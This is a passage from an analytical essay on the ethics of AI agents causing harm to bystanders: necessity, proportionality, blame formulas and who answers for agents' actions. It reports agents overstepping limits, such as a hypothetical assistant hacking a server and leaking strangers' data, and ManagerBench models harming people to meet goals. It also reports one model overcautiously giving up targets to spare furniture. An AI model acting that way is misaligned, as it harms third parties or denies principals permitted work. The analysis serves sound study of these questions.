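Firm A's fast run harmed the patients only as a side effect, but it was still justified only if the firm could not reasonably have avoided the harm (necessity) and the gain was worth the risk (proportionality). Necessity comes first, because if the firm could have achieved the same gain without the harm, there is no point in weighing one against the other.

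### Useful harm and necessary harm

A harm can be useful to the actor and still be unnecessary, if they had a less harmful option whose burdens they should have accepted. For example, taking down the clinic's page brings customers to firm A's paid booking service, but advertising or a lower fee would too. *Be Considerate* (Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2021) repeats a starker example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, in which a robot sent out for coffee kills everyone in the shop who stands between it and the purchase, when it could have queued.

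Judging necessity therefore starts with a list of what the actor could have done instead. In the original example, firm A had more choices than running its agent fast or slow. The agent could have started fast and slowed down if its requests began to fail. Suppose it would notice the failures within a minute. If B's agent were running fast too, about 4 patients would be unable to book instead of 40, and A's agent would finish about nine minutes late. Each minute is worth one booking to firm A, as before, and the firm puts the chance that B's agent runs fast at 20%.

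| What firm A could do | Expected patients locked out | Expected cost to firm A, in bookings |
|---|---|---|
| Run fast whatever happens | 8 | 0 |
| Run fast, but slow down when requests fail | 0.8 | 1.8 |
| Run slow from the start | 0 | 10 |
| Not collect the list | 0 | the whole value of the list |

The firm clearly did not need to keep running fast when requests failed. By slowing down at that point, it would have given up 1.8 bookings' worth of time on average and spared patients 7.2 lost bookings. It is less clear whether the firm had to run slow from the start, which would have meant giving up another 8.2 bookings' worth of time to spare patients the remaining 0.8 lost bookings.

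### How much cost an actor must bear

Walzer demands that people make some sacrifice to reduce the side effects they cause, so an operator cannot justify choosing the cheapest method by saying that it meant no harm. A pilot who could hit a factory more accurately by flying lower, within range of the guns, may have to fly lower. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy finds Walzer convincing, and adds that whether someone has minimised the harm depends on their circumstances and the options open to them. But Walzer's demand sets no clear limit on the sacrifice, and flying low enough to spare every civilian might mean certain death for the pilot.

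The philosopher Seth Lazar, writing on necessity in self-defence and war, sets the limit by comparing an option with each less harmful one and asking whether the extra protection it gives the people under threat justifies the extra harm it risks. He weights the harms morally, so an injury to an innocent person counts for more than the same injury to an attacker who has made himself liable to it. On his account, an actor must take the less harmful option unless it would add enough risk to their own side to justify the greater harm.

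Lazar's cases are about lives, and firm A stands to lose only time, but the comparison works in the same way. The lack of an agreed scale for weighing these losses matters less than one might expect. Firm A should have slowed down when requests failed as long as a patient's lost booking counts for at least a quarter as much as an equal loss to the firm (1.8 ÷ 7.2), which almost anyone can accept. It had to run slow from the start only if a patient's booking counts for more than ten times as much (8.2 ÷ 0.8), which is open to argument.

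If firm A had read the clinic's notice and put the chance at 60%, the second judgment would leave much less room for disagreement. Slowing down when requests failed would still leave an expected 2.4 patients locked out and would cost the firm 5.4. Running slow from the start would cost only 4.6 more, so the firm would have to do it if one patient's booking counted for about twice as much as one unit of the firm's loss. That weight seems reasonable for people who had no part in the firm's business.

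### Asking and giving up are options too

An agent that cannot finish its task without causing harm can also stop, or ask the person who set it running. In an example from Singapore, an agent does neither. According to The Business Times' *Who is accountable when an AI agent decides?*, a working group of lawyers and technologists convened by the country's Infocomm Media Development Authority published a discussion paper on accountability for agents in May 2026. In the example, a woman's personal assistant agent has to sign her up for a class at midnight, but the server holding the data it needs about her is down for maintenance. The agent hacks the server, gets her data, and leaks other people's personal information. Its written reasoning shows that it recognises the hack is a serious step and that it would normally check with her first. It goes ahead because she is asleep and the class might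 fill up.

The break-in got the agent what it needed, but it was not necessary. The agent could have sent a message that might wake her, waited for the maintenance to end, or given up on the class. At worst, she would have lost a place in one class, which is too small a loss to justify exposing strangers' data. If an agent does not consider failure an option, almost any harm will look necessary, because the remaining options all involve doing whatever it takes to succeed.

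The operator's permission would not have made the break-in acceptable. She can agree to spend her own money or risk her own files, but the data and the server belonged to other people. When strangers bear the risk, asking the operator is useful mainly because it gives a person the chance to say no. The agent would still need permission from whoever runs the server. Similarly, firm A's agent could have asked the clinic for a copy of the list, which might have harmed no one.

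Asking for confirmation also has drawbacks. OpenAI (2025) discussed them in the October edition of its Model Spec, the public document describing how it wants its models to behave. Confirming every step would often be impractical, it noted, and constant requests over trivial actions could train people to approve everything. An agent should therefore save its questions for steps that are hard to undo or that affect people outside the task, and hacking a server meets both conditions.

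OpenAI's October 2026 edition contains an example in which the model should give up. As Clubic's *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions* describes it, a user tells the model to get a $150 flight-change fee cancelled by any means, but the airline makes exceptions only for bereaved travellers. The model may not invent a death in the family, so it has to admit that it failed and ask whether the user will pay the fee.

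### A measure of avoidable harm

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner combine the chance of avoiding a harm with the cost of doing so in a single number, the degree of blameworthiness. To compare what someone did with one alternative, we calculate

degree of blameworthiness = *δ* × (*N* − *c*) / *N*

Here *δ* is how much more likely the bad outcome was under the action than under the alternative, and *c* is how much more the alternative would have cost. Neither can fall below zero. *N* sets how much the extra cost excuses the action. We repeat the calculation for every alternative and keep the highest result.

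The cost accounts for cases like Bob's. Bob could have saved Tom only by giving up his own life. He did nothing, and Tom died. Tom's survival depended entirely on Bob's choice, so *δ* is 1, but we don't usually blame people for refusing to sacrifice their own lives.

For firm A, we take the outcome to be that 40 patients cannot book. The firm estimated a 20% chance of this if its agent ran fast and zero if it ran slow, so *δ* is 0.2. Running slow would have meant 10 fewer bookings than running fast. With *N* at 40, the degree of blameworthiness relative to running slow is 0.2 × (40 − 10)/40 = 0.15. If we instead use the 60% that the firm would have estimated after reading the notice, the degree is 0.6 × (40 − 10)/40 = 0.45.

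Those figures leave out the option of slowing down when requests fail. Slowing down would also have prevented the loss of all 40 bookings, at an expected cost of only 1.8, so the degree of blameworthiness relative to that option is 0.2 × (40 − 1.8)/40, or about 0.19. Because the highest result counts, ignoring a precaution with a low expected cost makes the firm more blameworthy, as it should.

The result depends heavily on *N*, which has to be larger than the cost of any available action. Beyond that, Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner leave the choice to whoever makes the judgment, and expect it to vary with the situation. Blame falls towards zero as the alternative's extra cost approaches *N*, so *N* is roughly the largest sacrifice we would blame someone for refusing to make. Choosing 40 means that a delay worth 40 bookings would have excused the firm completely. The table compares running fast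 with running slow for other values of *N*.

| *N* | Degree at the firm's estimate of 20% | Degree at 60% |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| 20 | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| 40 | 0.15 | 0.45 |
| 400 | 0.20 | 0.59 |

Anyone who uses the formula has to state how great a burden an actor should bear, because the formula doesn't determine this. Stating it is useful when two people disagree about blame and can't see why. They may find that they agree about the risk and differ only about *N*.

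The formula also has no separate term for the size of the harm. If 4,000 patients had lost their bookings instead of 40, with the same probabilities and costs, the result would still be 0.15 unless we also raised *N*. The formula doesn't count the good an action achieves either. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner say someone who turns the trolley away from five people is fully blameworthy for the death of the one person it kills, since pulling the lever raised the chance of that death from 0 to 1. They are measuring blame for a single outcome, but whether the action was justified overall depends on what it achieved.

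### Ten minutes against eight bookings

The proportionality test weighs the harm against only the extra good that the harmful option produces. The full list of appointment times might be worth 500 bookings to firm A, but a slow run would have produced the same list. The fast run saved ten minutes, which was worth 10 bookings, so the harm should be weighed against those 10.

Compared with the 8 expected lockouts, that puts the fast run ahead by 2 in a simple sum. Someone who thinks only the total matters should therefore prefer the fast run to the slow run, but the run that slows down when requests fail does better than either.

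A lesser-evil justification requires the good to be much larger than the harm, so a net gain is not enough when the firm takes the gain and strangers take the loss. A gain of 10 bookings is not much larger than a loss of 8. On the 60% estimate, the firm risked 24 lost bookings to gain 10, so the run would not be justified even if a net gain were enough.

Numbers of this kind leave out some factors that bear on proportionality. The Stanford Encyclopedia cites Peter Cataldo's report that Catholic moral tradition assesses proportionality along five dimensions: how bad the effect is, how far it depends on the act, how closely it follows the act, how certain it is, and how strong the obligation is to prevent it. Most of these count only moderately against the hurried run. A lost booking is a modest harm, it was not certain, and it also depended on firm B. But firm A had a strong obligation to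 prevent it, because doing so would have taken only a little of its time.

The judgment changes if the ten minutes matter more. Suppose firm A's agent is booking an emergency appointment for a customer who needs to see a doctor that day, and the clinic will stop taking bookings in ten minutes. A slow run would finish too late, but that doesn't yet make the fast run necessary. Someone could phone the clinic, or the agent could read only that day's times, which might take two minutes at the slow speed. People often overlook alternatives like these when a decision is urgent, even though the stakes are high.

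Now suppose that nobody at the clinic answers the phone, and that its page lists appointments in no particular order, so the agent has to read everything. The fast run is then the only way to find the appointment in time. If the appointment is worth as much as 200 ordinary bookings, the good is 25 times the expected harm on the firm's estimate and about 8 times on the better-informed one, which is proportionate on any plausible standard. The agent's run is also less blameworthy. With *N* raised to 250, so that it exceeds the loss from missing the appointment, the degree of blameworthiness relative to a slow run is 0.04, compared with 0.19 for the run that only saved ten minutes.

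Some of the patients locked out may also have emergencies. If one in a hundred does, the run puts an expected 0.08 urgent cases at risk to help one, or 0.24 on the higher estimate. The firm may still go ahead, though the margin is narrower than it appeared from the count of ordinary bookings. Even then, the firm may owe something to the patients who lose out.

### Penalties for side effects

An agent will weigh harm to bystanders only if something in its training or instructions makes it do so. An early approach was to change the reward an agent learns to maximise, often by penalising the agent for reducing its *own* ability to do other things later. This can stop a robot from breaking a vase, but it may not protect the clinic's patients, since an agent that has already copied the list loses little when the page fails.

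Alamdari and colleagues instead made the agent's reward depend on how other people and agents would fare. In its basic form, the reward when the agent finishes includes

*α*₁ × (the agent's own reward) + *α*₂ × (the expected future reward of others)

They call *α*₁ and *α*₂ caring coefficients. With *α*₂ at zero, the agent ignores everyone else.

They tried versions of this in a simple grid world where two agents each had to build a box in a factory, and there was only one key to the factory. With *α*₁ fixed at 1 and both agents acting at the same time, the first agent's behaviour changed at two points:

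| *α*₂ | What the first agent does | First agent's reward | Second agent's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| below about 0.011 | leaves with the key | −24 | −123 |
| between about 0.011 and 1 | returns the key on its way out | −25 | −33 |
| above 1 | lets the second agent go first | −33 | −25 |

The first agent loses 1 by returning the key and saves the second 90, so returning it becomes worthwhile once *α*₂ exceeds 1/90, or about 0.011. It loses 8 by letting the other go first and saves the other 8, so doing that requires a coefficient above 1. The coefficient plays the same role as the weights in Lazar's comparison. An agent that collected the list for firm A would slow down when requests failed if its coefficient were above 0.25.

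Raising the coefficient doesn't always make an agent safer, because protecting one bystander can burden another. In another example, one agent owns a garden on the shortest path to an exit and loses 20 points whenever somebody walks through it. An agent that ignores the owner cuts through, and one that gives the owner a weight of 1 walks round. At a weight of 10, it spends 50 points on a fence, which forces a third agent to take the longer path too.

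Alamdari and colleagues also tested a version that lowers the agent's reward when others end up worse off than they began but does not raise it when they end up better off. This is closer to a duty not to harm, but they concede that an agent might still do some harm and offset it with just enough good.

The method needs an estimate of what other people value, and the researchers did not try to solve how to get a realistic one. Different people's rewards may also be on different scales. In the grid world, the researchers knew exactly what the second agent lost without the key, but Firm A's agent has no such figure for a patient it will never meet.

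### What developers tell their models

Developers of language models also write rules for how the models should treat people outside a task. In its 2025 Model Spec, OpenAI told its models to minimise side effects, especially irreversible ones, to keep each action proportionate to the goal, and to prefer methods that caused little disruption to users and non-users. It barred them from hacking or deceiving without explicit authorisation, and from going beyond the agreed scope of a task even if doing so seemed good for the user. The models also had to treat side effects as real even when they were probably in a test. These rules cover much of what necessity and proportionality require, and the agent in the Singapore example would have broken several of them.

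At that time the rule on side effects was at "root" level, so no user or business could override it. In the edition of 29 October 2026, OpenAI moved it to "user" level and gave clearer guidance on authorisation and trade-offs, according to Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026). Users can explicitly override rules at that level. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, on the blog thezvi, describes the change as regrettable and includes an assessment by one of Anthropic's models that it makes no practical difference, given what users could already do.

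The change makes sense for side effects that fall on the user, who may decide whether an agent should delete their old emails without asking. It makes much less sense for side effects on strangers, because a user has no authority to waive a protection that exists for someone else. Other parts of the document still limit the damage. OpenAI has reorganised it around five values, including minimising harm, and the absolute prohibitions remain. But a ten-minute outage of a clinic's page could be too minor for a prohibition on serious wrongdoing to cover, and the user can switch off the default that would otherwise guard against it.

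Anthropic relies more on judgment than on rules. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) asks its model, Claude, to weigh many values that may conflict, and to count physical, psychological and financial harm to third parties against an action. This suits proportionality, which requires weighing, but it also leaves a model more room to rationalize breaking into a server because a class is full.

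Neither document shows how models actually behave. OpenAI says its current models do not yet fully reflect the new edition, according to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*.

### When the goal can be reached only through harm

*ManagerBench* (Simhi, Herzig and colleagues, 2025) tested how models choose between meeting a goal and avoiding harm. Each model played a manager with a target, such as raising a farm's crop yield, and chose between two options. One met the target but harmed people, for example by causing minor injuries to farm workers. The other harmed nobody but performed worse. In a parallel set of scenarios, the option that met the target damaged only cheap, replaceable objects such as furniture, and the benefit clearly exceeded the damage. A model with good judgment should usually reject the option that meets the target in the first set and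 choose it in the second. The main test used 2,440 scenarios across both sets.

The researchers then repeated the test with the added instruction "Make sure that you achieve your goal. Nothing else matters". The table gives results for five of the models, and newer models have since replaced all five.

| Model | Avoided harming people | Met the target at the expense of objects | Avoided harming people after the added instruction |
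|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3-32B | 21% | 97% | 1% |
| GPT-4o | 44% | 97% | 9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 56% | 85% | 1% |
| GPT-5 (high reasoning effort) | 87% | 44% | 76% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 96% | 13% | 90% |

Qwen and GPT-4o usually chose to harm people. Claude Sonnet 4 almost never did, but it also gave up its target in 87% of cases to protect things like furniture. That is a failure of proportionality too, because an agent weighing harm would treat a scratched desk as less serious than an injured worker.

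When Simhi and colleagues asked the models which of the two options was more harmful to people, their ratings broadly matched those of human volunteers. The researchers conclude that the models recognise harm but give it too low a priority. Still, all of the models became more cautious as the share of people harmed rose, and several were more willing to cause harm when the benefit was larger.

That last result is not obviously a fault, since under proportionality a larger benefit can justify more harm. The volunteers judged which option was more harmful and how realistic the scenario was, but not which option a manager ought to choose. *ManagerBench* still counts every choice to harm people as a failure, however large the benefit. Some of those choices might be defensible, particularly where the injuries were minor, so the scores may overstate how often the models chose wrongly. But proportionality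 can't explain the effect of the added instruction, which made Gemini 2.5 Pro choose harm in over 99% of cases without changing the harm or the benefit.

Simhi and colleagues also acknowledge that a choice between two options keeps models from proposing a third. The test can therefore show how a model ranks harm against its goal, but not whether it would look for a harmless way to reach the goal, which is what necessity mostly requires. Agents doing real tasks can look for alternatives. In the British AI Security Institute's tests, the agents that acted against real people and organisations could have reported that they were stuck instead.

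## Which people answer for what the agents did

Firm A could easily have prevented the harm to the clinic's patients, and it didn't. But several people at the firm may each have done part of the work, and another company trained the model that the firm's agent runs on. Before blaming anyone, we need to know who could have prevented the harm and who could have recognized that they should.

### The candidates

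*Moral responsibility for unforeseen harms caused by autonomous systems* (Porter, 2021) discusses four conditions of moral responsibility. A responsible party must have contributed to the harm and had control and knowledge. It must also be the right kind of agent, usually taken to mean one that can recognise moral reasons and act on them.

The table applies the last three conditions to each candidate. A user here is someone who instructs an agent that another party runs, such as a customer who asks firm A's booking assistant for an appointment.

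| Candidate | What it controls | What it can know | Can it respond to moral reasons? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI agent | each step of the run | what its tools and instructions reveal | doubtful |
| User | the request | usually little about how the agent works | yes |
| Operator | the goal, the agent's access, and whether it runs at all | the task and the places where the agent will work | yes |
| Developer | training and built-in limits | how the model tends to behave over many runs | yes |
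| Organisation as a group | its rules and who checks what | whatever its staff know between them | through its staff and procedures |

The AI agent had the most direct control over the outage, and it might change course if someone told it that patients need the page. But it is a poor target for blame because it probably doesn't understand what losing a booking means to a patient. Porter holds that today's systems are not moral agents, but that future ones might come to care about others in a way that gives them a small share of responsibility.

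An organisation can be at fault even if none of its staff did anything very wrong. Suppose a salesperson at firm A chose the goal, an engineer set the speed without knowing the page's limit, and a manager who knew the limit assumed the engineer had checked it. It would be harsh to blame the whole outage on any one of them. The firm could have required somebody to compare the speed with the limit, and it can respond to criticism by requiring this in future. But if the manager had noticed the problem and kept quiet, blaming only the firm would let her off too lightly.

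The remaining possibility is that nobody is responsible.

### The argument for a responsibility gap

A responsibility gap is a situation in which a machine has done harm and no one seems to deserve the blame. Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, argued that machines that learn would create such gaps. His argument has four steps:

1. People are responsible for a result only if they know the relevant facts and have control over what happens.
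2. With an ordinary machine, the manual gives the operator control by describing what the machine will do. If you burn your house down while using a candle normally, you are responsible, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is.
3. A machine that learns while in use changes the rules by which it acts, so neither its manufacturer nor its operator can predict or control what it does.
4. Neither of them is therefore responsible for what it does.

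In one of Matthias's examples, a robot pet learns that galloping saves battery power and runs into a small child. The manufacturer didn't program it to gallop, and the parents only switched it on. Matthias thinks society is unlikely to give up such machines, so it will have to face the responsibility gap.

Sparrow (2007) argues in *Killer Robots* that it would be unethical to use autonomous weapons in war, because nobody could justly be held responsible for the deaths they cause. He imagines an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who are trying to surrender. He considers holding the programmers, the commanding officer or the machine responsible, and concludes that none of them justly could be. In his view, a war can be just only if someone can be held responsible for the deaths, because grieving relatives are entitled to know who decided to kill and why.

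Many of today's agents run on models that stop changing once their training ends, so they don't quite fit the third step of Matthias's argument. But their actions still depend on what they encounter during a run, which makes them hard enough to predict for the argument to apply. The problem is Matthias's inference from not being able to predict a particular action to not being responsible for the result. A firm that can't predict its agent's next request can still foresee that heavy traffic may keep patients from booking. Matthias concedes in a footnote that a manufacturer might be responsible for *selling* a learning lift without a proper warning of its dangers. He calls this a different point, but it is the main one for bystanders, because the decision to release or run the machine exposed them to the danger.

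The philosopher Johannes Himmelreich also rejects the premise about control. He argues that commanders can control whether autonomous weapons do harm even though they don't choose each target, and that being in command can make them responsible.

Sparrow also assumes that if an agent acts autonomously, no one else can be responsible for what it does. This seems false even of people. If a landlord sends a man he knows to be violent to collect the rent, and the man chooses to break a tenant's arm, the man is fully responsible, but so is the landlord. The assumption is even weaker for a machine that is not a moral agent, because the machine cannot take any of the blame.

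Some gaps in responsibility remain. If a carefully limited run triggers a fault that nobody could have suspected and patients' records leak, perhaps no one is to blame. Peter Königs, another philosopher, asks those who believe in such gaps to explain when they arise and why we should worry if they do. We already accept that some accidents are nobody's fault. Matthias himself says that nobody would be responsible if a technician on Earth lost a remotely controlled vehicle on Mars because of a sandstorm and a twenty-minute radio delay. If AI agents made such accidents much more common, that would be a reason to limit their use, but not to blame people who weren't at fault.

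### Being blamed, answering and taking responsibility

Daniel Tigard denies that there is a responsibility gap. He argues that holding someone responsible can take several forms, including demanding an explanation or a change in behaviour, and that these practices can adapt to new technology. His reply works best if we distinguish these forms, since an explanation from the operator does not show that anyone deserves blame.

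Porter makes a similar distinction. A harm is *attributable* to the people who decided to delegate a task to an autonomous system, even if they didn't control the system or know what it was doing when the harm occurred. These people include the system's user and those who designed or approved it. They are also *blameworthy* if they were negligent or if the purpose of using the system didn't justify the risk it imposed on others.

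In one of her examples, David manages a care home and uses robots to help residents stand up. The robots adapt to each person, and specialists helped develop them. One resident, Tom, expresses what he wants in an unusual way while a lawnmower is running outside, and the robot wrenches his shoulders and wrists. Porter attributes the injury both to David and to the people who designed and approved the robot. If the robots spare staff and residents a good deal of pain, and everyone took proper care, none of these people may deserve blame. But Tom can still expect David to explain why he trusted the robot and what he will change. The clinic's patients can expect the same from firm A, which is also to blame because it put them at risk to save ten minutes.

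A person can also take responsibility without deserving blame. Trystan Goetze argues that people who build computer systems are morally entangled with what those systems do, and should take responsibility for the harm the systems cause even if it wasn't their fault. Parents do something similar when they apologise for a window their child has broken.

Some philosophers have suggested that a senior person could promise in advance to accept responsibility for whatever an autonomous machine does. This would give victims someone to turn to, but it can't settle who was at fault. If an engineer hid a warning from the executive who signed the promise, the engineer is still the one to blame. The promise also means little if the executive loses nothing when the machine hurts someone.

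### The delegation puzzle

Delegation seems to offer a way around the doctrine of double effect. Suppose a manager at firm A orders an agent to take down the clinic's page so that patients will pay to book through the firm. The outage locks out 40 patients and brings the firm 80 bookings' worth of business. If we require three times as much benefit when harm is a means, as in the earlier illustration, the benefit would have to be worth 120 bookings, so the order is wrong.

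Suppose the manager tells the agent only to find more customers, expecting it to take the page down. The agent uses the lockout as a means, but the manager can say that she chose only a harmless goal and that the lockout was, for her, a foreseen side effect. A benefit of 80 against a harm of 40 would then justify the run. Yet she has only given a shorter instruction, and the patients lose as much as before.

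One reply is that the means the agent chose are also part of the manager's plan. Mangan's third condition forbids achieving the good effect through the bad one, no matter who chose the means. The manager expects to gain customers because patients can't book, so giving the agent a shorter instruction doesn't help her meet the condition.

Operators usually face a harder case, in which the agent *may* choose a harmful means. Suppose the agent has a 20% chance of taking the page down and an 80% chance of advertising. Either method brings in business worth 80, and running the agent costs 4, so the run is worth 76 to the firm. To apply Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's test, we look for the outcomes that, if they were going to happen anyway, would make not running the agent at least as good as running it.

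| What would happen anyway | Value of not running the agent |
|---|---|
| neither | 0 |
| the lockout, in the 20% of cases where the agent would cause it | 16 |
| the advertising, in the other 80% | 64 |
| both | 80 |

Only the last row reaches 76, so by this test the manager intends both methods, even if the manager regrets the lockouts. In the same way, Louis intended both deaths when he planted the bomb at the lunch table. If the chance of a lockout were only 2%, guaranteeing the advertising alone would be worth 78.4, more than 76, so the lockout would no longer count as intended.

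The test therefore separates a manager who is counting on the harmful method from one who merely can't rule it out. The boundary is at 5% here because the running cost is 5% of the gain. If the agent were almost free to run, even a very unlikely lockout would count as intended, yet the running cost doesn't seem morally relevant. The test is therefore better for showing what the manager was relying on than for drawing a sharp line.

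Yao (2026), in *Acting with AI*, takes a more lenient view of people who delegate. The paper is about liability, but it draws on the philosopher Michael Bratman's view that intentions are parts of plans that guide what we do later. On Yao's account, when someone gives an agent only a goal, their plan includes only that goal, and the agent fills in the rest. In one case, Sebastian Heyneman asked an agent to arrange a speaking slot or some meetings at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, it agreed to a sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs. Yao argues that such a general request shouldn't authorise a commitment of that size, and that those who built or supplied the agent may be liable for failing to limit it.

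That seems fair to Heyneman if he had no idea that the agent might commit him to pay. It doesn't excuse a manager who expects an outage, because she left the means to the agent knowing what it would probably do. Yao allows for this, since a user who knowingly approves the means can be liable too. In the case of the agent that attacked the Matplotlib maintainer, Yao says the operator's liability depends on how much freedom they knowingly gave it and whether they ignored warning signs.

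### Whose proxy is the agent?

A different reply treats the agent as a stand-in for a person. Thoma (2022), in *Risk Imposition by Artificial Agents*, describes artificial agents that are not responsible themselves as moral proxies, or extensions of the agency of the people they act for. If firm A's agent is the manager's proxy, she can't treat its choice of means as a stranger's choice. But Thoma's main concern is that it is often unclear whose proxy an agent is. It may act for an individual user, or for a designer or regulator who can influence many agents at once.

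The answer can change which risks seem reasonable. Firm A's original fast run gains 10 bookings but has a 20% chance of locking out 40 patients. The expected net gain is 2, but a cautious person might refuse a 20% chance of a net loss of 30. A developer whose agents make 1,000 such runs at unrelated clinics can expect a net gain of about 2,000 bookings, with almost no chance of an overall loss. Thoma argues that, from the developer's level, an agent should be neutral about risk because the total result will almost certainly be better.

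By the same calculation, the developer can expect about 200 outages and 8,000 locked-out patients. The developer can therefore be almost certain that outages will happen, while each operator faces only the possibility of one. The favourable total doesn't justify those outages either, because the firms gain and the patients lose.

Thoma adds that it seems unfair to hold users responsible for a choice that they couldn't control and that makes sense only over many cases. If the developer decides how much risk its agents take and operators can't change the setting, the developer should answer for it. The operator still answers for choosing to run the agent near a page that patients need. Treating the agent as a proxy thus identifies who should explain a choice, but it doesn't show whether that person intended the harm, since the developer may never have heard of the clinic.

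### The duty to control what one delegates

We can often judge a delegation without deciding what the operator intended. Suppose the manager could have told the agent to leave other organisations' websites alone, and that this would have cut the chance of a lockout from 20% to 2%, and the expected number of locked-out patients from 8 to 0.8, at no cost to the firm. If she left the instruction out, most of the risk was unnecessary, and a side effect that someone could have avoided without any loss is not permissible under double effect.

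This duty is stricter when the delegate is an AI agent. A human contractor who saw that the easiest way to find customers was to shut patients out might refuse to do it, and would deserve blame for going ahead. The operator can't rely on an AI agent's conscience in the same way, so she has to supply more of the judgment herself by limiting its access, capping its spending, or requiring it to ask before affecting strangers.

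Because no limit is perfect, a 2% chance of a lockout remains. Here the doctrine does favour the person who delegates, which seems right, because someone who has done what she reasonably can to exclude a harmful method, and doesn't need it, differs from someone who hopes her agent will use it. The person who delegates still has to show that the remaining risk was proportionate.

### When a later choice reduces earlier responsibility

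Someone else's final decision can reduce a person's responsibility, but how much it does so depends partly on the precautions that person took. Suppose a developer limits its agents to a safe amount of traffic, and firm A's manager deliberately removes the limit to cause an outage. Her choice greatly reduces the developer's responsibility, because she understood what she was doing and the developer had taken reasonable precautions against an outage. If the developer knew that half of its customers removed the limit, the limit would no longer be a reasonable precaution, and her choice would excuse the developer much less, although she would be just as much to blame.

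An AI agent's choice doesn't have this effect by itself, because the agent can't take over the blame. But the choice can show that the operator could not have foreseen the harm. Yao suggests checking the agent's records for a chain of steps connecting the operator's goal to the harmful act. An outage that brings in customers is connected to the goal of finding customers. If an agent sent to copy appointment times started using the clinic's computers to mine cryptocurrency, there would be no such connection. Yao compares this to an employee abandoning the job to pursue his own purposes, after which the employer is no longer liable for what he does.

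The comparison is helpful as long as the operator had no warning. The developer may still be responsible, since it is better placed to know that a model sometimes abandons its task. An operator who has seen an agent do this and runs it again is knowingly taking the risk.

### How people divide blame between a human and an AI

*Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026) reports five experiments with British and American participants. In the basic story, a user tells an AI system to make money, and the system decides to hack bank accounts to do it. Participants rated each party from 0 to 100 on how much it caused the losses, how much blame it deserved and how well it could foresee the outcome. In the first experiment, which had 50 participants, the average blame rating was 78 for the AI and 45 for the user.

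The second experiment, with about 160 people, varied how much the user decided:

| What the user specified | Blame for the user | Blame for the AI | Foresight of the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| the goal and the hacking | 87 | 47 | 81 |
| only the goal | 50 | 74 | 42 |
| neither | 49 | 73 | 41 |

People who leave the method to an AI therefore seem to receive much less blame. But the ratings for foresight fell at least as sharply, so participants may have blamed the user less because they believed the user didn't foresee the hacking. The experiment doesn't show how people would judge a user who expected the AI to hack the accounts, which is the case in the delegation puzzle.

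The third experiment reversed the roles, so that an AI told a human to make money and the human decided to hack the accounts. Participants rated the human's blame at 94 and the AI's at about 25. They thus blamed a human more than an AI in the same role, whether that role was choosing to hack or only setting the goal.

In the fourth experiment, Carro and Lagnado added a developer who had either skipped security tests or ignored their results. Participants saw the developer as a major cause. Including the developer lowered their ratings of the user but hardly changed their ratings of the AI. This is evidence against the worry that people will stop looking for a responsible human once an AI has acted, although a second human can make the first seem less important.

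The last experiment split the AI into a language model that planned the hacking and a tool that carried it out. When the user had specified only the goal, the user's blame rating was 28, compared with 50 when the story described a single AI system. The user had done the same thing in both versions, and participants didn't have to divide a fixed total of blame. If this result holds beyond one story about bank accounts, an operator could look less guilty merely because its software has more parts. A judge should guard against this mistake, since adding a component reduces the operator's knowledge or control only if it makes the system harder to understand.

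### Following the choices or finding the owner

Two recent proposals would keep the focus on people. Martin Hilbert, a communication professor at the University of California, Davis, traces human choices through five layers, according to The Brighter Side of News' *New legal framework determines who's to blame for a rogue AI*. The table applies these layers to the version of the clinic example in which the agent's goal is to get customers.

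| Layer | A choice that could matter in the clinic example |
|---|---|
| Objective | The developer rewards the model for completing tasks and ignores the effects on others |
| Training | The developer includes few examples of the model giving up a harmful plan |
| Deployment | Firm A lets the agent send unlimited traffic |
| Instructions | A manager tells it to find more customers |
| Care afterwards | Nobody checks why sales rise whenever the page fails |

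At each layer, Hilbert asks who made the decision, whether it caused foreseeable harm when a reasonable alternative was available, and how to divide the responsibility. A user who deliberately bypasses good safeguards and a company that ignored a known weakness can both be responsible for the same harm. Hilbert doesn't offer a formula for exact shares. He also warns that it may be hard to separate the contributions of several companies, get evidence from inside their systems, or track later changes, and that court cases may take years while a system stays in use.

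Harvard Magazine's *Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?* describes how Jordi Weinstock, Joshua Joseph and Jonathan Zittrain of Harvard draw on medieval English dog law to classify AI systems. They sort systems by how dangerous they are and whether a person or organisation can be held accountable for them. They call a low-risk system with a clear owner a Pomeranian, such as New York City's business chatbot, which wrongly told employers that they could take a share of workers' tips. A system that helps decide which emergency patients to treat first is a pit bull, which needs closer regulation but still has an owner. An open model that thousands of developers have copied and modified is a fox, and a dangerous system without meaningful oversight or an identifiable owner is a wolf. Weinstock proposes digital dog tags that would identify an agent's owner and what the agent may do.

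A tag would have helped the clinic, which could otherwise see only a flood of requests from unknown addresses. But identifying the owner doesn't establish who was at fault. The magazine presents the intrusion at Hugging Face as a version of the wolf scenario, although OpenAI owned and ran those agents, and an owner who loses control of a dog still owns it. Hilbert's layers handle such cases better, because applying them means examining the choices that made the loss of control possible. The dog tags would be more useful at the start, when a victim doesn't yet know whose choices to examine.

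### Does talk of motives excuse companies?

In August 2026 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel published an account of the Hugging Face intrusion that described groups of OpenAI's agents as "civilizations". Olson (2026), in *Don't be seduced by the language of AI*, criticizes Patel for writing about the agents' frustration and sacrifice, and argues that such a story distracts readers from the fault of people at OpenAI. Anil Seth, who studies consciousness, made the same complaint in a post that Marcus (2026) reprints in *Dwarkesh Patels’s wildly popular but dangerously misleading account*. Seth added that this language could lead us to misunderstand why the agents acted and encourage calls for AI rights.

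Others think avoiding human terms is also dangerous. Hurley (2026), in *How AI's humans talk about human-like AI*, quotes Henry Shevlin, a philosopher at Google DeepMind, who warns that if we think of AI systems as mere tools, we will expect them to be more passive and less capable than they are. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* accepts that attributing intent to models risks absolving the people who built them, but argues that a company can be responsible for a model it doesn't fully control.

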